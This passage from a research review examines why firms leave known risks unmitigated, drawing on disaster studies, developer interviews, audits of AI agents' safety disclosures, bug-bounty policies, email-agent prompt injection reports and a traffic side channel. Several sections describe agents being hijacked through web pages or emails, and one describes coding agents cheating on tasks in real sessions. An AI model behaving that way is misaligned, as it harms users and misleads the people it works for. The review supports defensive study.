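Resources for the Future's *Who Holds On to Their Flood Insurance* found that close to 30 per cent of the single-family policies in force in 2012 had lasted more than six years. This is compatible with the finding that policies lapse quickly, because a policy that lasts ten years appears in ten yearly counts and one that lasts a year appears in only one, so any single year's count contains many long-lasting policies. A core of policyholders seem to keep their insurance for years, while a large number come and go.

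### Companies that a hurricane narrowly missed

Company managers might be expected to respond to disasters better than households, since committees and investors can correct their mistakes. Dessaint and Matray (2017) tested this in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*. Companies hold cash partly as a reserve against sudden losses, so the amount gives some indication of how much danger their managers see.

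Dessaint and Matray studied 15 hurricanes between 1989 and 2008 that each caused more than $5 billion of damage. They compared changes in cash holdings at firms headquartered in counties just outside the disaster zone with changes at firms farther away, a method known as difference-in-differences. The nearby firms were on average 35 miles from the nearest affected county and 390 miles from the worst-hit one. The method suits this question because chance largely determines a hurricane's path and one hurricane doesn't make another more likely in the following years, so the nearby managers had seen a disaster at close range without any change in their own risk.

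Over the next year, the nearby firms increased their cash by 1.1 percentage points of total assets, or about $15 million on average, compared with the distant firms. The increase disappeared over the following year. Nearby firms also became more likely to mention hurricane risk in their official filings, and those that did raised their cash about three times as much.

A hurricane reduces the market value of a firm it hits by about $14 million on average. The nearby firms added roughly that amount to their reserves, although they had only a 6 per cent chance of a major hurricane. This comparison exaggerates the error, because a firm still has the cash it sets aside, and a reserve is useful only if it can cover the loss. The timing is better evidence of a mistake. If an extra $15 million made sense a year after the hurricane, it should also have made sense before the hurricane and two years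 after it.

Dessaint and Matray also examined several rational explanations:

- If managers had learned that the danger was greater than they thought, they should have kept most of the extra cash for many years, because one or two quiet years say little about a rare event.
- If the hurricane had disrupted or boosted the regional economy, sales, income or investment should have changed, but the researchers found no such change.
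- Local disruption also can't explain why American firms in earthquake zones held more cash after violent earthquakes abroad.

Professional investors show a similar pattern. *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk* (Alok, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) found that fund managers in a disaster region avoided shares in disaster-zone companies much more than distant managers did. The difference shrank over time, and better local information did not explain it.

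These managers became more cautious after a near miss, whereas people in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments took more risk, possibly because the managers could see the damage nearby. That would make this what Dillon calls a vulnerable near miss. But their firms raised their cash holdings only the first two times a hurricane passed nearby. A developer that has already read about several attacks on other companies' agents might likewise do nothing about the next one.

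### Whether companies learn from accidents

In coal mining, researchers can measure safety directly. Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, studied 20,864 American mines that had 938 fatal accidents between 1983 and 2006. BYU News reports that after a fatal accident, the chance of another at the same mine fell by about 85 per cent for two years. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident reduced the chance of a fatal one by 7 per cent for a year.

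The 85 per cent reduction may be based on only a few accidents. An average mine has a fatal accident once in 250 years, according to BYU News. At that rate, across the two years following each of the 938 accidents, we would expect only seven or eight more in total, so an 85 per cent reduction would mean about six fewer accidents. The real numbers would be higher because large or dangerous mines have accidents more often than average, but the estimate is probably still less reliable than we would expect from a sample of this size.

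Madsen's data could not show why the effect faded. He guessed that staff turnover, which was 37 per cent a year in mining, played a part. If new and long-serving workers were equally likely to leave, only about a tenth of those present at an accident would still be there five years later. The effect could therefore fade even if everyone who stayed remembered the accident perfectly. The same thing could happen at an AI company when the engineers who dealt with an attack leave.

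Companies that launch rockets and satellites may retain lessons better. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) found that these organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and forgot what they learned from failures more slowly. According to the University of Colorado Denver, failures in this industry are high-profile and hard to conceal. A company whose AI assistant leaks data may be able to hide the failure much more easily, or may never discover it.

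The launch study is open to a serious statistical objection. It is one of a group of studies that predict each outcome from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tried this method on simulated data. They generated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes, so there was nothing to learn. In one simulation, each earlier failure still appeared to reduce the chance of another by about 3 percentage points. Across their simulations, results looked statistically significant nearly half the time, when they should have done so about 5 per cent of the time.

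Part of the problem is how the method groups attempts. Attempts with the same number of earlier failures form a group, and all of them are successes except the last, because a failure raises the count and starts a new group. Within each group, failure therefore seems to become more likely as successes accumulate. The next group starts with successes again, and the method attributes this improvement to the failure.

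Bennett and Snyder did not repeat Madsen and Desai's analysis, so the launch result may still be correct. With a corrected method, they found no direct evidence that liver-transplant surgeons learned from failed operations, and in some versions of the analysis a failure made another one more likely. Their objection remains influential, and in 2026 their paper won an award from the journal that published it. The awards committee, quoted by the Academy of Management, concluded that qualitative studies are more informative on this question unless researchers apply such corrections. Bennett and Snyder do not list Madsen's coal study among their examples, but it also uses earlier accidents to predict later ones, so its results call for some of the same caution.

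Drug companies provide a different kind of evidence because researchers can see where their effort goes. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) argue in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* that a serious error pushes a company towards safety and away from other aims, and that the company later drifts back. Of the 146 drug companies they examined, 48 had a serious error between 1997 and 2004. The University of Texas at Austin reports that after an error, companies applied for far fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected with new clinical trials, but the extra caution then declined.

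Some of this may not be forgetting. The study counted a regulator's refusal to approve a drug as a serious error, and a company that wants to reverse a refusal may have to run more tests even if its attitude to safety hasn't changed. Once it has answered the regulator's questions, it can sensibly return to developing new drugs. To show that a company had shifted too far back towards new drugs, researchers would need to know how much testing its current drugs required.

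### Pressures that companies face

Unlike households, companies with shareholders are under pressure to meet earnings forecasts every quarter. When eBay's earnings for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent per share below analysts' forecasts, its share price fell by 22 per cent. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) investigated whether managers put workers at risk to avoid such a fall. It compared firms that met or just beat the forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably, because firms that barely succeed are more likely to have made a special effort to do so.

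OHS Insider reports that about one worker in 24 was injured at firms that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other firms. After the researchers allowed for other differences, injury rates were still 5 to 15 per cent higher when a company met or just beat its forecast. Caskey and Ozel give two likely reasons on the CLS Blue Sky Blog: companies cut spending that may include safety training and oversight, and employees work faster or longer.

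Caskey and Ozel think managers and workers lose sight of safety when they concentrate on a financial target, which would be a form of myopia. But managers could also be putting safety at risk knowingly. The link between earnings targets and injuries was weaker in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and in firms that did a lot of work for governments, which can refuse bids from companies with poor safety records. Caskey and Ozel suggest that these costs make injuries harder to overlook, but the same costs would also deter a manager who was aware of the risk and would otherwise have judged missing the forecast to be worse.

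Financial analysts can also make workplaces safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that firms with more analysts following them have lower injury rates, and that managers at these firms are more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. This can be consistent with the earlier finding, because many observers may improve safety in general while pressure to meet a forecast just within reach worsens it for a quarter. An AI developer with a release date to meet may face a similar temptation to cut testing, and outside evaluators who publish their results could partly offset it.

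### Risk officers, insurers and regulators

Large companies also have specialist help that most households lack. *Mastering Catastrophic Risk* (Kunreuther and Useem, 2018) draws on interviews with directors, executives and managers at more than 100 large American companies in the S&P 500. Kunreuther told Knowledge at Wharton that firms had put very little emphasis on unlikely events before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Since then, many have appointed specialists to think about them.

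*A Framework for Risk Management of Extreme Events* (Kunreuther 2012), a set of interim project slides, describes how one consumer company chooses which risks to assess. Each business unit starts with a list of 105 risks and picks the 50 that apply to it. It scores those on likelihood, impact, the effectiveness of existing mitigations and how fast the risk would develop, then assesses the top ten. Such a list makes it harder to forget a risk, but one ranked eleventh may get no further attention even if a cheap measure would reduce it.

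One of the project's hypotheses was that firms focus on how unlikely a catastrophe is until one happens, and the executives' comments fit this. A safety manager at an energy company cited the disaster in Japan, BP's Macondo oil spill and two Gulf hurricanes as reasons not to dismiss an event as impossible. Another energy company had sent all its repair crews to one area after Hurricane Rita in 2005, and a manager said the mistake helped it prepare for Hurricane Ike in 2008.

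In 2012 the researchers had yet to test the hypotheses, and the interviews alone cannot show whether they are true. Wharton Executive Education notes that all of the leaders had already faced crises. People who have been through a disaster may exaggerate how careless they were before it, and there was no comparison group of firms that had avoided one. The interviews are more useful for showing how a company can keep acting on a lesson. Kunreuther gives the example of the bank Morgan Stanley. After a truck bomb exploded at the World Trade Center in 1993, the bank's security chief drilled employees in evacuating the building. Eight years later, all but six of its 3,700 employees in the South Tower got out before it collapsed.

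Kunreuther says that insurers, whose job is to estimate risks, charged nothing extra for terrorism cover before September 2001, and that most refused to provide it afterwards. The attacks gave insurers some reason to change their minds by showing that terrorists could cause far larger losses than before. But such a sudden change suggests that they had hardly considered the risk until then.

Insurers and regulators can influence firms by making neglect expensive, without changing how managers think. In Madsen's study, a fatal accident at one mine made accidents at other American mines 2.5 to 3 per cent less likely. BYU News reports that this effect strengthened after three or four years, probably because of tighter regulation, while the mine that had the accident was already losing its safety gains.

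### Households and companies compared

The table compares the findings for households and companies. "Supported" means that the records show the pattern expected from the bias and that the researchers found the main rational explanations inadequate. "Mixed" means that a rational explanation fits the records about as well as the bias does.

| Bias | Households | Companies | Status in companies |
|---|---|---|---|
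| Myopia | Many drop flood cover within a few years, but some may be short of money | Injuries are more common when firms only just reach earnings forecasts | Mixed |
| Amnesia | Take-up returns to its old level within about nine years, partly because people move | Extra cash disappears within two years, and mines lose their safety gains within about five | Supported, though staff turnover may explain part of the fading in mines |
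| Optimism | Most flood-exposed properties have no cover, but its price may put people off | Executives recall having ignored unlikely events | Mixed |
| Inertia | A policy lapses if the owner does nothing, but records can't show why the owner did nothing | No direct test | Untested |
| Simplification | Owners respond to floods on the news whether or not they are relevant | Managers respond to nearby hurricanes although their own risk is unchanged | Supported |
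| Herding | Owners respond to news of floods, but nobody measured whether they copy other buyers | Mines become slightly safer after accidents elsewhere, which could be learning or regulation | Untested |

The best-supported entries for companies show how managers' attention rises and falls, but not which level of precaution was right. Dessaint and Matray argue that firms held too much cash after a hurricane, whereas economists who study floods usually argue that households hold too little insurance before a flood. If AI companies tightened their agents' permissions after a well-publicised attack and relaxed them a year later, that would suggest their attention had shifted. Researchers would still need an independent estimate of the risk to tell whether the companies had been careless before the attack or overcautious after it.

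Inertia and herding could be easier to study in AI companies than in the industries above, because software keeps dated records of its settings. A researcher with access to those records could see whether deployers kept a supplier's default permissions after learning of an attack, and whether they changed the permissions soon after a competitor did.

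## Surveys of developers and audits of released AI products

Outsiders rarely see a software company's internal records, so they can ask the people who build AI products how they deal with known risks, or examine what companies publish about their released products. Unlike the experiments and disaster records, this evidence comes from the AI industry itself. But developers can be wrong about their own reasons, and a company can take precautions without disclosing them.

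### Why developers of agents leave risks unmitigated

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who were building AI agents for users, most commonly for customer support, IT work and corporate services. Each developer ranked five risks they had rated as relevant to their own product and explained the order. They then diagrammed one risk their team had tried to reduce, showing its causes, its consequences and the team's controls. The researchers counted how many developers raised each theme.

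| Obstacle to mitigation | Developers who raised it (of 35) | Explanation it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering cost of adding and maintaining controls | 22 | The fix costs too much |
| Controls that behave inconsistently | 17 | No adequate fix exists |
| Unclear or limited ownership of the risk | 15 | The team that could act doesn't bear the loss |
| Lack of mature controls | 13 | No adequate fix exists |
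| Controls that make the agent perform worse | 12 | The fix costs too much |
| Competing business priorities | 10 | The fix costs too much |
| Time pressure | 9 | The fix costs too much, or myopia |

The counts overlap because one developer could raise several obstacles. They are also minimums. Nine developers brought up time pressure, but the other 26 may have felt it too without mentioning it.

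Most of these obstacles could be sensible reasons for a firm to decline a control. The engineering cost continues after release, since a team has to update its controls as new kinds of prompt injection appear. Controls can also reduce performance. The mailbox assistant, for example, would perform worse if it could no longer act on what it reads. To make their agents safer, 15 developers had fixed some of the agents' actions or responses in advance, eight had limited the agents' tools, and seven had made the agents ask a person for approval. Lee and colleagues point out that such measures work by removing the freedom that makes an agent useful.

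The developers who complained of inconsistent controls were concerned that many controls use a language model to check the work of another, because the checker can also make unpredictable mistakes. One developer called this "another point of failure". Another had added a disclaimer to deal with possible wrongdoing by the agent, and admitted choosing this bad solution because it was easy.

Unclear ownership can keep a company from adopting a control that would benefit it as a whole. One developer's agent relied on another team's tool, which had a vulnerability that the other team did not consider a priority, so the developer's team had to look for a workaround. This was an externality between two teams at the same company. It may also be an example of the bystander effect that Roy-Stang and Davies proposed, although the developer's team tried to act and had no control over the code.

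The developers were more willing to act on risks that threatened the product. Fourteen prioritized risks that would spoil the agent's work, 13 prioritized risks that would put users off, and 11 prioritized risks that could bring trouble with regulators. They paid less attention to job losses and wider threats to privacy. One developer did rank the exposure of personal data highly, because clients kept asking about it. This fits the externality explanation well, because harm to outsiders affected the developers' priorities mainly when a customer or a regulator could make it the firm's problem.

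Developers also tended to rank a risk higher when nobody fully understood how to mitigate it, and lower when the fix looked easy. This may be harmless if the easy fixes were already being handled. But if teams also address low-ranked risks last, an easy fix could go undone for months because everybody regards it as trivial. That would help explain why products lack controls that take little effort to add, such as logging. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers recorded how developers ranked the risks but not what their teams did next.

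Interviews are a poor way to detect over-optimism, because people don't usually think their own beliefs are too optimistic. One developer worried little about agents making up tool calls, because they "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models". That may have been true of the developer's agent, and we would need its actual error rate to tell whether the developer was too optimistic.

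All 35 developers worked for one large company with an AI ethics board and had already worked on the risks of agents, so they are probably more careful than the average developer. They may also have preferred to mention respectable obstacles, such as cost, than to admit forgetting something or never thinking of it. The interviews are therefore good evidence that cost and unclear ownership matter even among careful developers, but they can't show that bias is rare.

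### Developers who know the risks but lack a method

Most companies that sell AI products build on a model that someone else trained. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied developers who work this way, interviewing 16 of them for about an hour each and surveying 86 practitioners. They compared the developers' concerns with 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm and near-harm from AI systems. They excluded strictly safety-critical software, where rules already require formal safety engineering.

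The developers generally knew well how AI components fail, but their responses varied greatly. Gao and colleagues judged the developers' work weakest in the early stages, when a team prepares a project and chooses a model. A team that picks a model without checking how easily an attacker can hijack it may not discover the weakness until it has built a product around the model. By then, its remaining options are to add filters or cut the agent's permissions.

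Ignorance of the danger therefore explains little of what these developers failed to do. More often, they lacked a method for addressing it. Their main reported difficulty was a lack of concrete guidance, and they also complained of poor documentation and too few standard tests. Nine of the IBM developers likewise said agents were too new for their organisation to have established practices or experts to consult.

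Mitigation takes more effort when guidance is missing, because every team has to work out its own approach. Developers can also use the lack of guidance as an excuse. David C's public advice on prompt injection includes steps that a small team could follow, so it matters whether a developer never looked for such advice or looked and found nothing that applied. Neither the interviews nor the survey can distinguish these cases. A trial could, by giving a short checklist to some teams and not to others. If the teams with the checklist did no better, a lack of guidance was probably not the main obstacle.

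### Risks that companies recognise and risks they mitigate

Surveys of companies cover many more organisations, though in less depth. In December 2025 and January 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed people responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations. In *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), McKinsey reported that 74 per cent considered inaccuracy a highly relevant risk and 72 per cent considered cybersecurity highly relevant. For almost every kind of risk, fewer organisations were working to mitigate it than regarded it as relevant.

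The same gap appeared in an earlier McKinsey survey of 1,684 people in April 2023. FM magazine's *Investing in generative AI is a balance between risk and reward* gives some of the results:

| Risk, April 2023 | Considered it relevant | Were working to mitigate it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 56% | 32% |
| Cybersecurity | 53% | 38% |

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, from the AI research institute Stanford HAI, again described mitigation as lagging behind the risks that companies acknowledged. The gap has therefore lasted for more than two years, but the surveys had different respondents, so they don't show whether it has grown.

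A company can recognise a risk and reasonably do nothing about it. It may use AI only for small internal tasks, or rely on its supplier's safeguards. In April 2023, many companies had only just begun to use language models and had had little time to act. The size of the gap between recognising risks and mitigating them is therefore weak evidence that companies were making a mistake.

Comparing the gap across risks is more informative. In the latest survey, McKinsey found it especially large for personal privacy and intellectual property infringement. Much of the harm from those failures falls on outsiders, such as customers whose data leaks and authors whose work a model copies, while inaccurate answers and cyberattacks hurt the company more directly. An externality would produce this pattern, but there is no obvious reason why optimism or myopia should be worst where other people bear the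 loss. There is also a technical explanation, since a company that only uses a model can do little about the copyrighted text that someone else trained it on.

Many experts also think incentives are part of the problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in three anonymous rounds, and they could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The specialists judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues conclude that those who ought to act have the wrong incentives. The study collected opinions about who is exposed and who should act, so it supports the externality explanation only indirectly.

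When McKinsey asked what prevented organisations from adopting responsible AI practices, nearly 60 per cent named gaps in knowledge and training, up from about 50 per cent a year earlier. Organisations that had made someone clearly accountable averaged 2.6 on McKinsey's four-level scale of how developed their practices were, compared with 1.8 for those that had not. This agrees with what the IBM developers said about ownership. But a company that takes AI risks seriously is more likely to put someone in charge of them, so the appointment may not account for the whole difference. McKinsey also sells advice to companies, so it has a commercial interest in finding that they need it.

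Only about 8 per cent of the organisations reported an AI incident, so most respondents were judging the danger without having seen it do harm in their own organisation. Hertwig and colleagues' experiments suggest that people in this position give rare losses too little weight. Some organisations may also have had incidents that nobody noticed, such as a successful injection that left no visible trace.

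The organisations that had incidents became less satisfied with how they handled them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which analyses the survey further, reports that 18 per cent rated their own response as excellent in 2025, down from 28 per cent in 2024. The share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. These figures are weak evidence of a failure to learn. Only 40 organisations (8 per cent of 500) had incidents in 2025, and about seven of them rated their response as excellent, so a few different answers would change the result considerably. Organisations that use AI more will also have more incidents, even if they learn from each one.

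### What companies publish about their agents

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public evidence of companies' precautions instead of asking the companies about them. They chose 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025, including chatbots that can use tools, agents that operate a web browser, and platforms on which businesses build their own agents. For each one, they tried to fill in 45 fields of information using documentation, websites, published papers and demonstrations. Eight fields concerned safety, evaluation and social impact.

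They found no information for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56 per cent), compared with 92 of the 1,110 other fields (about 8 per cent). The companies evidently know how to document their products, but they say far less about safety.

| Kind of agent | Safety fields without public information |
|---|---|
| Platforms for business agents | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat agents | 42 of 96 (44%) |

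Some of the missing information concerns basic protections. Among 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found seven consumer agents with documented defences against prompt injection, and nine agents of any kind with documented isolation, which keeps an agent's actions inside a closed environment. They found no documented safeguards for another nine. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests.

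An empty field does not mean that the safeguard is missing. The researchers wrote "None" when they had confirmed that something was absent and "None found" when they could find no public information. They did not attack the agents or test them in any other way. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30. A company with good unpublished safeguards could easily have said so, which makes the lack of comments slightly suspicious, but busy companies also tend to ignore requests from academics.

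HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, also offers a platform for building agents. The platform asks for a person's approval by default, and an outside firm has tested it for security weaknesses. HubSpot has published neither the test's methods nor its results, so customers can't learn whether the firm found any weaknesses.

Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, is a more worrying case. It carries out tasks without asking for approval, and in 2025 security researchers found several ways to hijack it through web pages. Perplexity knows about the problem, since it has published research on defences against prompt injection. But Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself and no outside testing, so the public can't tell how well the defences work in the product.

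Technical difficulty is a weak explanation for why developers publish so little about safety, since Anthropic had published something in all eight safety fields for its coding agent, Claude Code. Manus and Moonshot AI had each published something in only one. Commercial incentives are a better explanation. Publishing a good capability score attracts customers, but publishing an injection success rate of 8 per cent may put them off, even if competitors' unpublished rates are worse. Stanford HAI found the same imbalance in the models underneath these agents. Almost all leading developers published results on standard capability tests, but most of the entries for standard safety and fairness tests were empty. Stanford HAI adds that developers do test safety internally but seldom publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare.

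If developers' silence about safety leaves customers unable to tell which products are unsafe, a developer that spends money on resisting prompt injection can't easily charge for it. Some US states have begun to require some disclosure from the largest developers.

On platforms for business agents, it is also unclear who should provide the safeguards. Seven of the 13 platforms described safeguards that customers could set up, but did not describe any isolation. The platform's developer can't foresee every use, and the customer can't inspect the model, so each has some reason to leave the safeguards to the other. The bystander effect would do the most damage under this division of responsibility. The arrangement may also be sensible, since a customer who knows that an agent handles payroll can set tighter limits than a general supplier would. Whether it works depends on whether customers switch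 the safeguards on, and public documents don't include that information.

### Cheating in real coding sessions

We also can't learn from documents how often a failure reaches users. For reward hacking, the best available evidence is the cheating that Transluce found in real coding sessions. Laboratory tests often give a model an unusually tempting loophole, whereas the agents in these sessions were doing ordinary work for people who wanted it done properly.

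Measuring how often a released product cheats estimates the residual risk, because any cheating that occurs has got past the developer's mitigations. Such a measurement gives good reason to reject the idea that developers have solved the problem and that only artificial tests still provoke it. It does not show why the cheating remains. The developer may have used every measure that works, or may have left some out because they would lower the product's test scores, as the Qwen Team's monitor did.

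A comparison within one product would help show whether technical limits explain why a failure went unmitigated. In half of its sessions, a coding company could tell its model that it may skip a task it can't do, the remedy that worked for Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. If cheating fell sharply, it would be hard to blame technical limits for the earlier omission. The company would also learn whether customers preferred an honest admission of failure, which affects whether the measure pays.

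### Which flaws companies want to hear about

Companies often learn of flaws from independent researchers. Many publish a policy on how to report flaws and which kinds they accept, and some pay rewards, known as bug bounties. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies whose products make substantial use of AI.

Piao and colleagues could find no public way to report a flaw to 96 of the companies, or 36 per cent. Expense and technical difficulty don't justify this, because an email address for reports costs almost nothing and is easy to set up, although answering the reports does take staff time. Piao and colleagues think that many of these companies are young and put growth ahead of security. Some may also face less danger. Among companies that sell data science platforms, which outsiders may find harder to attack,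 68 per cent had no reporting channel, compared with 8 per cent of those that provide models. Some companies may also prefer not to receive reports, because afterwards they can no longer claim that they didn't know about a flaw. Rane criticises liability law for creating this incentive.

Only 48 companies, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how often these policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of flaw. Model extraction means copying a company's model by questioning it many times. Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its safety rules, and hallucination means a model stating something false as fact.

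| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The companies were most interested in reports of flaws that threaten their own property or the security of their systems, and much less interested in reports of false or offensive output, which mostly harms users and third parties. Such output accounted for 41 per cent of the public AI incidents that Piao and colleagues examined, but only 5 per cent of the companies accepted reports about it.

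This again looks like an externality, but there is also a practical reason. Reward schemes work best for specific flaws that an engineer can reproduce and repair, and a tendency to say false things is not such a flaw. OpenAI excluded such problems partly because they cannot be fixed directly, though it still accepts reports about them through another channel, without a reward.

Several companies explained their exclusions. Eight said that the flaw had no demonstrable effect on security, seven that the model was behaving as expected, five that nobody could reproduce the problem reliably, and four that the risk was low. Only two said that they could not patch it. GitHub called the low risk an acceptable tradeoff for a product that is easier to use. Right or wrong, these companies had considered the problem and decided to exclude it. We can't infer the same about the companies that never mentioned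 AI, where an oversight is more likely.

A policy that doesn't mention AI doesn't prove neglect either. Cursor's policy doesn't mention it, yet the company has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code through its agent. Companies also test their products privately and run invitation-only bug bounties, and Piao and colleagues couldn't see either.

Seven companies revised what their policies said about AI in 2023, and at least 20 did so in 2024. Some of these changes came late. Researchers had demonstrated model extraction by 2016, but no company explicitly invited reports of it until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The fault may still have received attention before then, since companies could have accepted such reports under their general rules.

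### Flaws in email agents that vendors had acknowledged

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported prompt injection flaws in email agents to 67 vendors and described in *Your Mailbox Is Mine* what the vendors did in response. Four of the vendors made frameworks, which other developers use to build agents, and 63 made finished applications.

| Vendors | Told of the flaws | Acknowledged them |
|---|---|---|
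| Agent frameworks | 4 | 4 |
| Email applications | 63 | 18 |
| Total | 67 | 22 |

Sixteen of the flaws received an identifier in CVE, the public catalogue that security teams use to track known vulnerabilities. Those flaws were still unfixed when Wu and colleagues published their results, so they withheld the identifiers to keep attackers from using them to find unprotected products.

Once a vendor had acknowledged the report, ignorance could no longer explain why its product remained vulnerable. The other explanations are harder to tell apart. The vendor may have been looking for a partial remedy, since it can't make a language model immune to prompt injection, or it may have decided that tighter limits would drive customers away. A three-week delay while engineers work on a flaw is quite different from a year's delay, but Wu and colleagues don't say when they told the vendors. Some of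 the reported flaws were still under review or being repaired.

The 45 application vendors that did not acknowledge the flaws may have disagreed with the report, worried about admitting fault or never read it. All four framework makers responded, perhaps because they have staff to handle such reports. The framework makers' delay is more serious because a weakness in a framework can affect every application built on it. The framework's maker bears only part of the resulting loss, and Tsoy's model predicts that a supplier in this position will spend too little on safety.

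### One flaw, one available fix and 28 providers

If every vendor leaves a flaw open, an observer can't tell whether they were unable or unwilling to fix it. A flaw that some companies fixed and others did not is more useful. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes one that affected products across the industry and is unrelated to prompt injection or reward hacking.

Chatbots usually send their answers a word or so at a time so the user can start reading at once. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each piece of data. Someone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or a government, can therefore record these patterns and train a program to guess the topic.

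McDonald and Bar Or tested this on 28 models. They asked each model whether money laundering is legal, using 100 different wordings, and mixed these questions with more than 11,000 unrelated ones. They then scored how well a program could pick out the money-laundering conversations without raising false alarms. The program scored above 97 per cent for 17 of the models.

They also tested three remedies. A provider can add a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of data, send several words together, or insert decoy messages. All three have drawbacks. For example, sending words together makes the answer appear less smoothly, and the decoys roughly doubled or tripled the traffic. None of the remedies fully solves the problem either. On one model hosted by Microsoft, random text lowered the program's score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent.

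That small fall matters a great deal when the topic is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, and an observer wants to catch a tenth of those. McDonald and Bar Or estimate that for an unprotected model with a score of 93.4 per cent, about 98 of every 100 conversations the program flagged would be false alarms. For the most exposed models, hardly any would be. They therefore think adding random text probably removes the practical danger from current techniques, though attackers may improve.

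Researchers reported the flaw to 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI dealt with it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Others declined to act, giving various reasons, and several had not replied by November despite repeated messages.

The same remedy was available to all the providers, so the lack of a fix can't explain why they differed. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had already added random text to its own AI products by March 2024, after another group of researchers demonstrated a related attack. Cost is a possible explanation, but at least four companies of very different sizes accepted it. A provider that declined would need to show that its costs were higher or that it had less to gain.

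Some providers had less to gain from further protection. The program scored between 82 and 84 per cent on Google's models and between 71 and 78 per cent on Amazon's, possibly because of how these companies send their answers. Google's models sent many words at a time, which McDonald and Bar Or suspect was for design rather than security reasons. Such a provider could reasonably conclude that it needed no further protection.

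Every provider faced this externality. The users most at risk are those whose government or network operator is watching them, and a user who got into trouble would probably never learn that the chatbot's traffic had exposed them. Because all the providers shared this incentive problem, it can't by itself explain why only some of them acted. Those that did may have had more to lose in reputation, or more business customers who ask about security, but we can't check this with the available evidence.

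OpenAI and Microsoft may also have overlooked or underestimated the danger. They began adding random text only after this warning, more than a year after Cloudflare had done so. Adding it had probably not become much easier in the meantime, so if it was worth doing in the autumn of 2025, it may well have been worth doing earlier.

But the warning did more than draw the companies' attention to the problem. It came with the prospect of publication, which would embarrass any company that had done nothing. It also showed that the new attack could succeed even against some models that send words in groups, whereas the earlier attack relied on the length of individual words. A company that had reasonably judged the first attack to be a minor problem could therefore have had good reason to change its mind. And since McDonald and Bar Or work for Microsoft, their report may have received more attention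 than an unknown researcher's.

McDonald and Bar Or do not name the providers that refused, and those names are the most useful missing fact. If those providers ran the models that leaked least, their decisions were probably reasonable. If they ran models that the program could read almost perfectly, they turned down a remedy their competitors were already using, and the remaining explanations would be unusually high costs, indifference to harm that fell on their users, or a mistake about the risk.

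## Case reports of organisations that knew of the fault

After a major accident, investigators can often establish who knew about a fault, whom they told and why the organisation carried on. But these investigations mostly cover organisations that had a disaster, so they are a poor guide to how often tolerating a known fault leads to one.

### The eroded seals on Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the space shuttle's two booster rockets, keeping hot gas from escaping. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued in an emergency teleconference against launching the shuttle Challenger the next morning, because the forecast was below freezing and they feared that the O-rings could fail. Managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven astronauts.

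Engineers first found that hot gas was eroding the shuttle's O-rings after its second flight, in 1981, and they documented the damage openly. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026), NASA took each safe return as confirmation that the joints could withstand some erosion. The launch schedule was also slipping. NASA had once expected people to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted a delay had to show that it was unsafe, and Thiokol's engineers, though seriously worried, had no proof.

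Safe flights are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Challenger's last launch was the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth. If every launch had carried a 4 per cent chance of disaster, NASA would still have had about a 38 per cent chance of completing the first 24 without one. The earlier flights were also a poor guide to Challenger's last launch, because no shuttle had launched in such cold before.

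The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance from a long study of this decision, published in 1996. In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. They had not needed to break any rules to reach this belief, because NASA's ordinary procedures had repeatedly given them grounds to accept the erosion. Vaughan was arguing against the popular "amoral calculator" explanation, in which managers knowingly weigh the benefits of breaking a safety rule against the risk and choose to break it.

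If Vaughan is right, NASA's managers needed someone with the authority to ask what evidence supported their belief that the O-ring erosion was an acceptable risk. Everyone involved remembered the erosion, and on her account bad incentives did not cause the error, so a larger penalty for a disaster would have done little.

### Commercial pressure and delegated certification at Boeing

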